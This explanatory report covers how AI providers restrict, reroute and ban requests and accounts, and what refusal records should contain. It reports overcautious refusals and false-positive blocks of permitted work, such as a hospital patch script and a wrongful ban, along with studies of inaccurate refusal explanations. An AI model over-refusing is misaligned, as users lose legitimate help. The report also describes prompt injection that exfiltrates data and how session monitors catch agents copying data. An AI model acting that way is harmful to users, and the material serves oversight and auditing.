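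Developers can name up to three fallback models instead of using the default route. The API tries them in order, and if they all refuse, it returns the last model's refusal. A hospital that has tested only one older model for its records system might prefer this, because the default route could send a request to a model the hospital hasn't tested. The list can include only models that Anthropic permits as substitutes, so a developer can't use it to get around the restriction.

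OpenAI lets users decide whether to change models while Codex runs an additional check. They can wait for the stronger model, though the check may end in a block, or retry with GPT-5.6 Luna, a faster and less capable model that doesn't have this check. OpenAI states that Codex won't silently switch models as part of this check.

### Why the conversation stays restricted

A flagged message can keep causing blocks because a language model has no memory between requests, so the application resends the whole conversation each time. If the curator's third message sets off the classifier and the curator then asks only for a shorter title, the new request still contains the third message. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) therefore advises developers to switch to the fallback model after a refusal and stay there for the rest of the conversation.

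Anthropic's API can do this automatically, with what the company calls sticky routing. After a fallback, the API records which model answered. If the next request in the conversation has fallback enabled, the API sends it directly to that model, which avoids an attempt that would predictably fail.

The record contains the name of the model that answered and a hash, a short code calculated from the conversation up to that point. It doesn't contain the conversation's text. The same text always gives the same code, so the API can recognise an earlier conversation when it comes back with a new message at the end. The record applies only within the customer's organisation and lasts about an hour. Anthropic doesn't guarantee the routing, so the API may try the original model again at any time.

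The restriction may continue after that hour. If the curator returns after lunch, the API will try Opus 5.5 again, but the classifier will check the same third message and probably block it again. Changing the third message is more likely to end the restriction than waiting. The new text produces a different hash, so the old record should no longer match, and the classifier no longer receives the wording it flagged.

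Agents complicate this because one task can involve several conversations. A main agent may give parts of a job to sub-agents, each of which makes its own calls to a model. If a sub-agent researching malware triggers a classifier, only that sub-agent moves to the weaker model, because only its conversation contains the flagged material. Bricken and colleagues state that the rest of a session in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, continues on Fable 5. The quality of one part of the job drops, and the user may not be able to tell which part from the finished report. If the sub-agent includes the flagged material in the summary it returns, the main agent's next request will contain it too.

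Sub-agents don't inherit the fallback setting. Even if a developer has enabled fallback for the main agent, a model call made from inside one of its tools needs the setting too. Without it, a blocked call produces a refusal with no second attempt. Retry buttons and background jobs also need the setting, since they often build their own requests. Anthropic recommends setting fallback in every request because a shared switch in the application can stop matching what the requests contain. It also recommends limiting retries per request rather than per turn, since an agent and its sub-agents can receive several refusals in a single turn.

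### Fewer tools

A system can also limit what the model can access while letting it answer freely, as ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode does. This mode addresses prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions to the model in a web page or document. An assistant that follows those instructions might put private data into a web address and open it, which sends the data to the attacker.

At its launch in February 2026, OpenAI's Lockdown Mode limited browsing to stored copies of web pages, so that no live request left OpenAI's network. It also switched off some other features. The user could still ask questions, write and work with existing material, but lost up-to-date pages and some of the tools that act on other systems. A stored page can still contain hidden instructions, and the model may follow them. The mode closes routes by which data could then leave. This is easier to guarantee than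 that a model will never follow hidden instructions.

OpenAI lets Codex users decide for each project which websites, if any, the agent may visit. The company cites prompt injection, leaked passwords and code with licence restrictions as reasons for care. A programmer could allow only the site that hosts the project's software packages. The agent could then install the packages it needs but couldn't look up an unfamiliar error message online.

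Both settings require users to foresee the danger, and those who never open the security settings get no protection from Lockdown Mode.

### Age-based modes

OpenAI also restricts ChatGPT according to the user's estimated age. In January 2026, it began to roll out a model that predicts whether an account probably belongs to someone under 18, based on signals such as the stated age, how long the account has existed and the times of day when the user is active. If the model predicts that the user is under 18, or the prediction is uncertain, ChatGPT switches to a version for teenagers. The user can still get help with homework, programming or a letter, but ChatGPT limits content such as graphic violence, sexual or romantic role play, and depictions of self-harm.

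An estimate of the user's age triggers this restriction, so it applies to every conversation until the estimate changes. An adult whom the age model takes for a teenager can't avoid the limits by rewording a request. They have to prove their age, for example by sending a selfie to an outside verification company, which means giving up some privacy to correct OpenAI's mistake.

### Paused agent sessions

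When an agent can change files, run programs or contact other computers, the developer can review each action before the agent carries it out. OpenAI recommends this for agents that can take sensitive cybersecurity actions. The developer's software compares each proposed tool call with the scope the customer has approved. It denies unauthorised actions and waits for a person's approval when an action is ambiguous or high-risk.

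Suppose a company has authorised an agent to test a copy of its online shop. The agent proposes to scan the copy, and the software allows it. The agent then proposes to scan a supplier's server that the shop connects to. That server is outside the scope, so the software denies the call, and the agent can continue with something else. When the agent proposes to restart the copy's database, which other teams may be using, the software pauses the session and asks an employee whether to allow it.

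A denial blocks one action. A pause preserves the finished work and lets the task resume later, but a task started in the evening may sit idle until morning. Requiring approval too often creates another problem, because an employee who has approved fifty harmless actions may not look closely at the next one.

OpenAI also recommends logging what the agent does and setting separate limits on file and network access, which still apply if the review is wrong. If the review is unavailable, the agent shouldn't act. This is stricter than the default behavior of several content filters when they fail, but it makes sense here because an unreviewed action can damage a real system, whereas many unreviewed answers do no harm.

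The developer has to build all of this. OpenAI's trusted access programme controls which models a customer may use, but it doesn't configure the customer's tools or define what the agent may attack.

Reviewing actions one by one can miss a pattern. Listing a folder, compressing it and uploading a file are all routine, but in that order they may amount to copying a company's data. A monitor that follows the whole session can detect this. In July 2026, OpenAI included this kind of monitoring when it restored a model built for long tasks. The longer a session runs, the more a user loses from a false alarm, so pausing the session is usually better than ending it. Stopping between two actions leaves the files in a known state, while stopping during a database update may leave the update half finished.

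### OpenAI's account-level restrictions

OpenAI's restrictions on accounts can begin with additional checks that slow down answers. If an account sends many requests that OpenAI's systems identify as potentially risky in cybersecurity or biology, the checks may run on everything it sends to GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra. In June 2026, OpenAI planned for the checks to cover ChatGPT and Codex together, so vulnerability research in Codex could slow down the answer to a recipe question in ChatGPT. OpenAI states that a notice about the checks doesn't by itself mean that the user has broken its rules.

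When suspicious activity passes certain thresholds, OpenAI may temporarily revoke an API customer's access to models it rates High or Critical for cybersecurity. These ratings come from its Preparedness Framework, the company's system for classifying dangerous capabilities. The customer's requests to these models then return an error with the code `cyber_policy`.

Who loses access depends on whether the customer labels its requests by user. A company that builds a product on the API can attach a `safety_identifier` to each request, a code unique to each end user. OpenAI can then restrict a single user, which it does after human review and warnings. If the requests carry no such codes, OpenAI may restrict the whole organisation. For example, if one of a coding service's 5,000 users tries to build malware, the other 4,999 could lose the model as well. OpenAI mentions no review or warning before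 it restricts an organisation.

Some organisations have a zero data retention agreement, under which OpenAI doesn't keep their content. For them, OpenAI also acts on individual requests. A single suspicious request may return the `cyber_policy` error, even in the middle of a streamed answer. OpenAI doesn't explain the difference, but it probably has to act while processing the request because it has less to review later. These organisations can also lose access for longer if their activity passes the thresholds.

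The revocation lasts seven days. A customer who believes it is a mistake and can't wait that long has to contact support. A hobbyist may be able to manage a week without the model, but a company whose product depends on it needs a second model ready in advance.

Acting on accounts has an advantage over refusing individual requests when each request looks minor. OpenAI found Russian-speaking users who were developing malware. Its models refused their direct requests for exploits and for keyloggers, programs that record what a victim types. But the users also got help with remote desktop tools and with the infrastructure for controlling computers after a break-in, which has legitimate uses. Refusals alone would have left them free to continue with the parts the models did not refuse. OpenAI disabled all the accounts involved and shared technical clues with other companies. It found no evidence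 that its models had given the users abilities they couldn't have got elsewhere, so the case is better evidence about detecting such users than about how much harm the bans prevented.

### The Codex rerouting of February 2026

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026. It was the first model the company treated as High in cybersecurity, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026). Automated monitors looked for suspicious activity, and account-level rerouting sent high-risk traffic to GPT-5.2, which was less capable in cybersecurity.

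Many users got no clear notice that they had been rerouted. At first, only the newest test version of Codex's command-line program displayed a message, although API logs showed which model had answered. OpenAI promised to extend the message to its other Codex products within days. In the discussion thread *Ask HN* (2026), a paying user said that Codex became much slower and began to feel different on the afternoon of 12 February. The user turned on detailed logging and found that the response listed GPT-5.2 as the model. A less technical user might have concluded only that the new model was disappointing.

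Identity verification may not have reliably restored access to GPT-5.3-Codex, since a user in the same thread reported being rerouted again after verifying. A participant in the OpenAI forum thread *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex* complained that the company was taking the model away through false alarms about cybersecurity. Some users blamed a bug that had flagged accounts by mistake. These individual reports don't show how common the problem was.

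OpenAI did not say how many users it had wrongly rerouted. It wrote that it expected the measures to affect "a very small portion of traffic", but this forecast doesn't show how many of the affected users were doing anything suspicious. The share of users affected can also differ from the share of traffic. For example, if the monitors affect 1% of traffic and the affected accounts are half as active as the average, they make up about 2% of accounts.

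### When an account is disabled

A ban removes all access at once, and a mistake can take days to correct. On 23 October 2026, OpenAI disabled the account of a security researcher known as log4j. Two days earlier, the researcher had published a description of how they gained full control of their own Samsung television to study the data it collected. According to CafeF's *Chuyên gia bảo mật bị OpenAI khóa tài khoản "oan* (2026), a Vietnamese news report, OpenAI's email gave only "Cyber Abuse" as the reason and included an appeal button. The researcher claimed to have lost about $500 in credit and denied using OpenAI's models to find or exploit vulnerabilities.

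OpenAI restored the account on 3 November. In an email, it apologised and acknowledged that it had "incorrectly deactivated" the researcher's access, according to *禁令解封！拆自家电视被封号，11天后OpenAI低头道歉，Anthropic不听* (2026) from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. OpenAI didn't mention reverse engineering (taking finished software apart to see how it works) in the email. But IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Anthropic AI Tools Restrict Users Trying to Remove Surveillance Ads* quotes an OpenAI engineer, Tarun Gogineni, who said Codex doesn't prohibit reverse engineering and users shouldn't be banned for it. He called the blocks largely accidental and said OpenAI was fixing the problem.

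OpenAI has admitted that the ban was wrong, though it hasn't confirmed which activity caused it. The case attracted a lot of attention online, so the 11 days the case took may be a poor guide to what an unknown customer can expect.

The Russian report *Пользователи ChatGPT жалуются на внезапные блокировки аккаунтов без предупреждения* (2026) collects complaints from November. One subscriber to the $200-a-month plan, whose account was deactivated without notice, suspected that the cause was connecting through servers in different countries. Another user reported that OpenAI had rejected two appeals, one within minutes and the other in about a minute. The user believed the decisions were automated, and the short times suggest the same.

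Nobody outside OpenAI can check these complaints, and people it banned for good reason also have a motive to claim innocence. OpenAI hasn't disclosed how many users the November bans affected. The complaints show that wrongful bans happen, but working out how often would require that number and the share of bans OpenAI later reversed.

### Ways out

A restriction can expire without any action from the user, but only if the signals that triggered it stop. OpenAI's additional checks on accounts have no fixed length, and new activity that looks risky can extend them. The checks will probably end for a student who spent one weekend on a hacking exercise, but a malware analyst produces the same signals every working day, so for the analyst the temporary restriction could last indefinitely.

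Editing the conversation helps when the trigger is a piece of text. The user can rewrite the message or remove the attachment that was flagged, or start a new conversation. This takes little effort, but the user may have to guess which passage to change, and a new conversation loses the earlier context. Attackers can edit too, and a system that tries to catch them by counting repeated attempts on an account will also count honest users' attempts to fix a false alarm.

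Verification suits the malware analyst better because it changes how the system treats the same work. CafeF reports that in OpenAI's own test, the specialist model GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95% of advanced security requests, while the ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5%. But an analyst needs approval for Daybreak Red to use the specialist model.

Someone who can't wait, has nothing to edit and doesn't qualify for verification can only ask for human review. OpenAI uses thumbs-down feedback on answers to improve its systems, but pressing the button doesn't count as a request for review or immediately remove the checks from the account. For repeated wrong blocks, OpenAI asks users to send support the exact message, the model, the time, the request ID if they have it and a short description of the task without sensitive details, and a user who has kept none of this has a weaker case.

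Kiến Thức's *ChatGPT, Gemini và Claude có thể khóa tài khoản vì lý do* reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all let users appeal full bans, but that none of them had published a uniform time limit for a decision by late October 2026. The article advises users to export their data regularly while they still have access, and not to open a new account to get around a ban, because doing so may break the rules and hurt their appeal.

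A user can finish an appeal and still not know how to avoid another restriction. In *Improving transparency around automated Cyber Abuse enforcement*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a developer describes building a tool that let a company's own users and administrators export account records. Such tools are common in business software, but code that copies account records in bulk can resemble data theft. The developer, whose appeal was already over, asks how to work with Codex on a legitimate project without setting off the automated enforcement again.

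## What a refusal should record

A refusal record is the stored data that lets someone later establish what the system restricted, which component did it, under which rule and why. The developer on OpenAI's forum finished an appeal without learning how to avoid the next restriction, and a better record might have helped.

The user needs the record to decide what to do next. A notice that content can't be shown doesn't reveal whether to reword the message, remove an attachment or apply for trusted access. The user also needs details to quote in a complaint, such as the exact message and request ID that OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* asks for.

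A well-written sentence may be enough for the user, but the application's developer needs to know which component acted, because the remedy depends on it. Another model may answer a request that a classifier blocked, but if a validation check failed, the developer must correct the input. The provider needs to know whether the block was a mistake and what caused it. An outside auditor checking whether the provider applied its rule consistently needs many records in the same format, so a sentence written for the user is of little use.

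### The fields in a Claude response

Anthropic documents an example in which Fable 5 declines a request and Opus 4.8 answers it. The main fields are these.

| Field | Value in the example | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| `model` | Opus 4.8 | The model that wrote the answer |
| `fallback` block | From Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 | The point where one model took over from the other |
| `trigger`, inside that block | Type `refusal`, category `cyber` | Why the first attempt ended |
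| `stop_reason` | `end_turn` | The answer finished normally |
| `stop_details` | null | Empty, because the request didn't end in a refusal |
| `usage.iterations` | Fable 5: 535 tokens in, 0 out. Opus 4.8: 412 in, 264 out | Every attempt and its size |

If the developer hadn't enabled fallback, `stop_reason` would be `refusal`, and `stop_details` would contain the category and an explanation. With fallback, the stop reason is the same as for any completed answer, so a developer who counts only `refusal` values would miss that a classifier blocked the first attempt. Anthropic recommends logging one event for each refusal and another for each answer from a fallback model, then tracking the difference between the two counts. Refusals in batches can also be miscounted, because a refused item comes back with the result type "succeeded".

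The `category` field has five possible values: `cyber`, `bio`, `frontier_llm` (help with developing competing AI models), `reasoning_extraction` and `general_harms`, which covers the rest of Anthropic's usage policy. Anthropic charges for a refusal that arrives before any output if the category is `bio`, `frontier_llm` or `reasoning_extraction`, but not if it is `cyber` or `general_harms`. The company says that the charge is meant to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards, and that it measured "low volumes of false positives" in the three billed categories as of September 2026. The rate of false positives could still be high if those categories receive few requests.

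The `explanation` field contains a sentence for people to read. The API names a model to try directly, in `recommended_model`, only when it had to skip the fallback. In an ordinary refusal, only the explanation suggests a next step.

The list of attempts in `usage.iterations` can also show how far a blocked attempt got. Suppose an application receives answers whole and a classifier stops Fable 5 partway through. The partial text is dropped, so the response looks as if the block came before any output, but the entry for Fable 5 still contains the number of tokens it wrote. If that number is 300, the request alone probably didn't trigger the block, and the developer should consider what the model had started to write.

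### What the response leaves out

When a refusal fits none of the five categories, its category is null, which Anthropic describes as a normal and permanent value, and its explanation is null too. The developer then knows that a classifier fired but not which part of the request to change.

The list of categories can also change. In June 2026, Bricken and colleagues listed only three categories, which did not include `frontier_llm` or `general_harms`. A chart of refusals by category could show `general_harms` rising from zero over the following months only because the label was new.

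The explanations also change. Amazon Web Services' *Fallback credit for refused requests (beta)* shows a `cyber` refusal from Fable 5 with the explanation that the request "triggered restrictions on violative cyber content". Anthropic's current example of a `cyber` refusal says the request "could enable cyber harm". The first wording implies that the content broke a rule, while the second mentions only a possible consequence. Anthropic tells developers to display this text but not to write software that depends on it. Anyone who may need to settle a complaint should also save the explanation as the user saw it, because the category alone won't be enough to reconstruct it.

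It can be hard to tell from the response which component acted. Anthropic's guide to streaming refusals describes model refusals as ordinary text, but Bricken and colleagues wrote in June that model refusals have the stop reason `refusal`, as classifier blocks do. Anthropic may have changed the behaviour, or one description may be wrong, so refusal counts from June and from later months may not cover the same events. If model refusals do arrive as ordinary text, a person or another model has to read the answers to count them.

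In Anthropic's Managed Agents service, which runs agents for customers, a refused turn can have the stop reason `end_turn`, and on some refused turns `stop_details` is null. Developers have to check both fields for the refusal marker.

Sticky routing sends later turns straight to the fallback model. No model declines anything on those turns, so the response has no fallback block and no trigger category. The developer can still detect the restriction because `usage.iterations` contains an entry for the fallback model and none for the requested one. But if the museum curator's third message triggered the classifier and the curator complains about the ninth answer, the developer can look up the reason only if the application saved the response to the third message.

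The most serious omission for an auditor is information about the detector. The June 2026 version of Anthropic's Ruby library defines six attributes for the details of a refusal: the type, the category, the explanation, the recommended model and two for a refund on the cost of switching models. None of them records the classifier's version, score or threshold, and Anthropic's current description of the response doesn't include these details either.

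Suppose a biologist's request was blocked in July and a similar one passed in September. Anthropic retrained the biology classifier in August, but the biologist can't tell from the two responses whether the second request passed because of the new classifier or the new wording. Without a recorded score, the developer also can't tell whether the July request barely crossed the threshold or scored far above it. Providers have a reason to withhold scores from users, since attackers could use them to adjust a prompt until it passes, but that reason is weaker for auditors.

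### What other providers return

OpenAI's Responses API gives model refusals their own content type, separate from ordinary text, so developers can count them without reading every answer. The API reports filtering separately. It can mark a response as incomplete with the reason `content_filter`, or return the error `cyber_policy` for a suspected cybersecurity violation.

The response object also has a field for the cybersecurity access programme that applied: `standard`, `daybreak_blue` or `daybreak_red`. This helps explain differences between customers. If a security analyst has approval for Daybreak Blue but the response shows `standard`, the analyst should check the project's settings before blaming the classifier. For agents that operate a computer, the API can return a list of pending safety checks, and the developer can include the acknowledged ones in the next message. The two messages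 record the warning and the developer's decision to continue.

OpenAI keeps a separate kind of record for agents that may be misinterpreting their instructions. *Misalignment monitoring* describes a system that reviews an agent's reasoning and actions and can stop the conversation, for example when the agent may be transferring sensitive data against the user's wishes. Developers can subscribe to alerts. *Retrieve a safety alert* lists the contents of an alert, including the time, the model, the request and response IDs, and one of four types of concern. The alert also has a `reason`, but OpenAI derives it from the type. For example, the reason for `potentially_unintended_data_access` is "Potentially unintended data access."

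The alert also has a `request_paused` field. A value of true means that OpenAI registered a block, but the agent may already have finished the action because the monitor works after the fact. OpenAI advises developers to check their own tool records and warns that alerts don't provide a complete audit history. It also states that a flag doesn't establish that the user broke a policy. Auditors therefore can't treat the number of alerts as a count of prevented harms or of violations.

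Google's *Safety and content filters* includes an example in which a filter blocks an answer from Gemini, Google's language model, and the response gives scores for four categories. Dangerous content has a probability score of 0.95, which Google labels high, and a severity score of 0.43, which it labels medium. Hate speech has a probability score of 0.11 and a severity score of 0.28. The developer chose the threshold and can use these scores to check whether the filter followed it. Under the setting that blocks only high scores, the filter should block this answer, because one of the two scores for dangerous content is high.

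Google deals with the problem of versions by not updating a model's configurable filters after release, so the model's name also identifies the filter. But a filter that is too strict stays that way until the next model. Anthropic, by contrast, could correct its biology classifier in August without releasing a new Fable.

However, developers don't get Google's scores by default. From Gemini 2.5 Flash onwards, the configurable filters are off unless the developer turns them on, and a filter that is off returns no ratings. Google's other filters, which developers can't configure, may return only a code such as `PROHIBITED_CONTENT` for a blocked prompt, and the reason can also be simply `OTHER`. Google provides a readable message about a blocked prompt only through its Vertex AI service.

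Microsoft Azure's errors can include the results of checks that found nothing. In an example on Microsoft Tech Community, a developer's own list of banned Chinese terms blocks a prompt. The error includes the list's ID, `ChineseBlockList`, and "safe" ratings for hate and self-harm. The developer can use the ID to find the list and correct the entry. The "safe" ratings show that those checks ran. A missing rating may mean that a check didn't run, because Azure has let requests through when its filter was down.

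| Provider | Where a restriction appears | Detail that helps a later review |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Refusal marker or fallback block in a successful response | Every model tried, in order |
| OpenAI | Refusal text, an incomplete response or an error code | Access programme in force |
| Google | Block reason for a prompt, finish reason for an answer | Probability and severity scores |
| Microsoft Azure | Error with a result for each category | Checks that passed and the ID of a matching blocklist |

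No row contains everything an auditor would want. The field names also differ so much that an auditor would have to translate the records into a common form to compare providers.

### How a test log records fallbacks

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has built such a common form for its own use in Inspect, its software for running tests on models and logging the results. UK AISI's *Fallbacks* explains that Inspect turns Anthropic's `refusal` into its own stop reason, `content_filter`, and keeps the category and explanation. Inspect also has a field for all the categories triggered, which matters if a request about hacking laboratory equipment sets off both the cybersecurity and biology classifiers.

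Unrecorded refusals can distort a test score. Suppose a model gets 100 cybersecurity tasks, a classifier blocks 20 of them, and the model solves 60 of the other 80. By default, Inspect still scores a task after a refusal, usually as zero. The model's result is then 60%, although it solved 75% of the tasks that weren't blocked. Researchers can instead set Inspect to treat a refusal as an error. If fallback is enabled, a weaker model takes over after a refusal, and its successes can count towards the stronger model's score. Inspect therefore logs both the requested model and the one that responded, and totals the fallbacks for each task.

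Inspect records a sticky turn in the same way as a fresh fallback, but with an empty list of handoffs. This solves the problem of the missing fallback block, as long as readers check the list. UK AISI's own example program for finding fallbacks doesn't check it, and labels every fallback with the explanation that the first model "refused this request". That is untrue of a sticky turn, because the first model never received the request.

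UK AISI also states that the API doesn't report the category of the original refusal when a fallback succeeds. Anthropic's current example includes it, inside `trigger`, but Bricken and colleagues' example from June has no `trigger`. Inspect may rely on the older form. Because of this difference, Inspect can't identify which refusals Anthropic billed, so it leaves their cost out of its estimates. Long-term records should include the API version that produced them.

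### Logging duties under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires logs only for high-risk systems. These include AI used to screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness, and AI that serves as a safety component in regulated products. A general chatbot that declines a virology question is not normally high-risk, but a tool for ranking job applicants built on the same model probably is.

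Article 12 requires such a system to be able to record events automatically over its lifetime. The recorded events must help identify situations in which the system may present a risk and support monitoring after it is on the market. The article doesn't mention refusals or classifiers, and it sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. But if a classifier blocked one applicant's CV and a weaker model ranked it instead, the switch could affect that person's chances, so it is hard to see how a log that omitted the switch could serve its purpose.

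Article 19 covers the system's provider, and Article 26 covers the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. Both organisations must keep the automatically generated logs they control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, such as data protection law, provides otherwise. The recruitment company can't keep a classifier score that the model's developer never sent it. Neither article gives applicants a right to read the logs.

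The duties do not yet apply because the Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them (The National Law Review, July 2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed high-risk uses and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products.

A technical standard on logging events in AI systems, ISO/IEC 24970, may eventually fill in the details. It reached the stage of a draft international standard in 2025. National bodies vote and comment on such drafts, so a developer should check the current edition before building on it. Following an ISO standard is voluntary. Doing so creates a legal presumption of compliance with the AI Act only if the EU adopts the standard as a European standard and cites it in the Official Journal, and then only for the requirements it covers.

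### Reasons under the Digital Services Act

Article 17 of the EU's Digital Services Act applies to hosting services, which store information provided by users at their request. If a hosting service restricts a user because the user's information is illegal or breaks its terms, it must send the user a clear and specific statement of reasons. These restrictions include removing or hiding content, suspending all or part of the service, and suspending or closing an account.

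An ordinary refusal probably falls outside Article 17. The chatbot doesn't remove or hide anything the user has stored, and the missing answer would have been the model's text, not the user's. Calling a refusal a suspension of part of the service stretches the word, because the system will still answer the next question. OpenAI's seven-day revocation of a customer's access to certain models fits the wording better.

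An account ban is on the list, so the main question is whether a chatbot is a hosting service. ChatGPT and Claude store users' conversations and uploaded files, which supports classifying them as hosting services. But storage is arguably secondary in a service whose purpose is to generate text. The Act became law in October 2022, shortly before ChatGPT's launch, and its definition of hosting doesn't address this case. Products that let users publish their own chatbots or share conversations are closer to hosting services.

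Even for a hosting service, Article 17 covers only bans based on information that the user provided. In November, a banned ChatGPT subscriber suspected that the cause was connecting through servers in several countries. A ban for that reason would qualify less clearly than one for a malicious file. The article also applies only if the provider knows the user's electronic contact details, so someone who uses a chatbot without logging in may get no statement.

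Where Article 17 applies, the statement must give the facts behind the decision, the rule the user broke and why the information broke it. It must also state the restriction's scope and duration where relevant, any use of automation, and how to challenge the decision. If Article 17 covered a ban like the security researcher log4j's, the appeal button in OpenAI's email would help satisfy the last requirement, but the words "Cyber Abuse" wouldn't be enough to meet the requirements to give the facts and the rule.

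### A proposed minimal record

The record below is an original proposal, not an existing standard. It combines the fields that providers already return with the others an auditor would need. The entries are invented. In the example, a hospital technician asked Opus 5.5 to repair a script that installs security patches, and a classifier blocked the request, although Anthropic itself categorizes such work as benign.

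| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Time | 3 November 2026, 14:02 UTC |
| Request identifier | req_4821 |
| Serving model | Opus 4.8 (requested: Opus 5.5) |
| Component | Cybersecurity classifier, before any output |
| Policy version | Cyber policy 6 |
| Classifier version | Cyber classifier 14 |
| Category | High-risk dual use |
| Score and threshold | 0.41, with blocking from 0.35 |
| Action | Fallback |
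| Duration | This turn and six more, until 14:40 |
| Notice shown | "Model switched", with a link to the help page |
| Review outcome | 5 November: false positive, benign under policy 6 |

An auditor can first check whether the software followed its own rule, which it did, because 0.41 is above 0.35. The auditor can then compare the category with the policy, which treats patching as benign. The error therefore came from the classifier, not from the policy or the surrounding software. If the policy had listed patch scripts as high-risk, the same block would have followed the policy, and the technician's complaint should have gone to the people who write it.

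The auditor can use the recorded versions to look for a cause. If the provider still has the text and reruns it on classifier 13, and the score is 0.22, then the new classifier caused the block, and other patch scripts from the same week may need review too. The duration shows how much the mistake affected the technician, who got seven answers from the weaker model over 38 minutes. The notice field shows that the technician knew about the switch, so the auditor doesn't have to rely on anyone's memory.

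An auditor can't tell from refusal records alone whether the provider treats similar customers alike. Suppose the classifier blocked 30 patch scripts from hospitals and 30 from banks. If hospitals sent 1,000 such scripts and banks sent 10,000, it blocked 3% of the hospitals' scripts and 0.3% of the banks'. The auditor therefore needs to know how many scripts each group sent. The auditor also needs a sample of requests that passed, with their scores, because a harmful request that the classifier missed never produces a refusal record. Review outcomes are also biased if the provider reviews only the cases that users complain about.

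A developer who uses Anthropic's API and saves every response could already fill in most of the record, but only the provider can supply the policy and classifier versions, the score, the threshold and the outcome of its own review. The provider could store these under the request identifier and give them to an auditor without sending them to every user. On later sticky turns, a short entry with the original request's identifier would be enough to connect the ninth answer to the third message.

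### How long to keep the data

Most of these fields are small and contain none of the conversation. The text of the request is far more sensitive, but a reviewer usually needs it to decide whether a block was wrong. Suppose a provider deletes text after 30 days, which has been OpenAI's usual limit for the API logs it keeps to detect abuse. The technician's complaint was reviewed after two days, so the reviewer could still read the script. If the technician had complained after 40 days, the record would still include the score of 0.41, but the script would be gone. A provider can reduce this problem by keeping the text until an open complaint is settled.

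The 30-day limit is also shorter than the six months the AI Act requires. A recruitment company can't count on its model provider to keep data that long, so it has to save its own copies of the responses as they arrive.

A provider that deletes the text of a blocked request can partly make up for the loss by keeping a hash of it. If the technician later sends in a saved copy, the provider hashes it, and a match shows that the classifier checked the same text. The provider can then rerun the copy on the same version of the classifier. The method fails if the technician has lost the text or changed a single character. The hash that Anthropic stores for sticky routing expires too soon to be used this way.

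Hashing data doesn't make it anonymous. OpenAI advises developers to hash a username or email address before sending it as a safety identifier, so that OpenAI doesn't receive the original. But anyone who knows the method and has a list of addresses can hash each one and look for a match. Hashes of short, common questions such as "What is protein?" can be matched in the same way. Adding a secret key to the calculation prevents outsiders from doing this. The identifier still links all of one person's requests, as it is meant to, and a series of blocked requests in a category such as self-harm can reveal a lot about that person even without the text.

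Customers with zero data retention agreements have the least information about why a request was blocked. OpenAI's safety alerts for their requests include the type of concern and the request ID, but the `reason` is null. When its monitor stops an agent, OpenAI tells developers to preserve the IDs, tool calls and application records, within their own data policies. A law firm that chose zero retention to protect its clients may not want to keep those records either. It could delete the text but keep the category, the versions and the action for each block, so that it could count restrictions and notice a sudden rise after a classifier update. It would have to review a disputed block while the person who made the request still had the text.

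## Whether the stated reason is true and how much to disclose

A refusal record can be complete and still give a false reason. "Reason" can mean the rule that fired, such as a rule to block cybersecurity requests that score 0.35 or more. It can mean the features of the request that raised the detector's score. Or it can mean the explanation a model writes when it declines or when the user asks why.

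The software that applies the rule can log exactly what it did. In the invented record of the hospital technician's patch script, the score of 0.41, the threshold and the classifier version are all accurate. The category is wrong for the script, but the record correctly shows that the classifier produced it.

The features behind a decision are harder to establish. With a linear probe, an engineer could list every activation and its weight, but a single activation rarely matches a concept a person would recognise, such as "exploit code", so researchers estimate which features mattered. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) describes a small model trained to classify a prompt and mark the words that justify the classification. In *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025) used sparse autoencoders, which re-express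 activations as features that are easier to interpret. They altered the features linked to refusal in two open chat models and checked whether the output changed.

A written explanation for a refusal may be invented, because a model generates it in the same way as any other text. If a classifier blocks a request and the user asks the fallback model why, that model has access to the conversation but not the classifier's score, so it can only guess. When the model itself refuses, the same model gives the explanation, but its decision to refuse may still be partly separate from its reasons. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) reports that "I don't know" and "I'm not allowed" refusals share a dominant direction in a model's activations, and that the type of refusal is specified afterwards. A model might therefore determine that it will refuse before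 it determines why, though the study examined activations and not written explanations.

### Experiments on stated reasons

Whether a refusal gives a reason, and which reason it gives, depends heavily on the model. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a study of how models word their refusals, found that Claude Opus 4.6 cited ethics in 92% of its refusals, while GPT-4o gave no reason in 92% of its own. The researchers suspect that the refusals without reasons, which came from older models, result from cruder safety training.

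*Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (Gondil, 2026) tested whether models can predict their own refusals. Each of four models first predicted whether it would refuse a request, then received the same request in a fresh conversation. The 300 requests covered ten sensitive topics and ranged from plainly safe to plainly harmful, and each came in three wordings.

| Model | Correct on all requests | Correct where it refused 20–40% of the time | Correct where it refused 60–80% of the time |
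|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95.7% | 77.8% | 78.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 93.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.9% | 66.0% | 69.1% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 80.0% | 55.6% | 66.7% |

When a request is tried in three wordings, a refusal rate of 20–40% generally means the model refused one and answered the other two. The subject was the same each time, so its danger can't be the whole reason for the refusal. Either the wording or chance made the difference, and an explanation that cites only the danger is incomplete. GPT-5.2 had 75 of these mixed cases, and it gave its highest confidence rating to 80% of its wrong predictions about whether it would refuse. Predicting a refusal is different from explaining it, but if a model often mispredicts its refusals, its explanations of them are doubtful too.

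Some guard models write out their reasoning before they give a verdict, but that reasoning may add little. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (2026) found that a small classifier that writes no reasoning scored as well as a far larger guard that does. The internal states the researchers examined already lay in the "harmful" region, and a probe's confidence barely changed. The researchers also note that the scores may be equal because current tests are too easy for reasoning to help.

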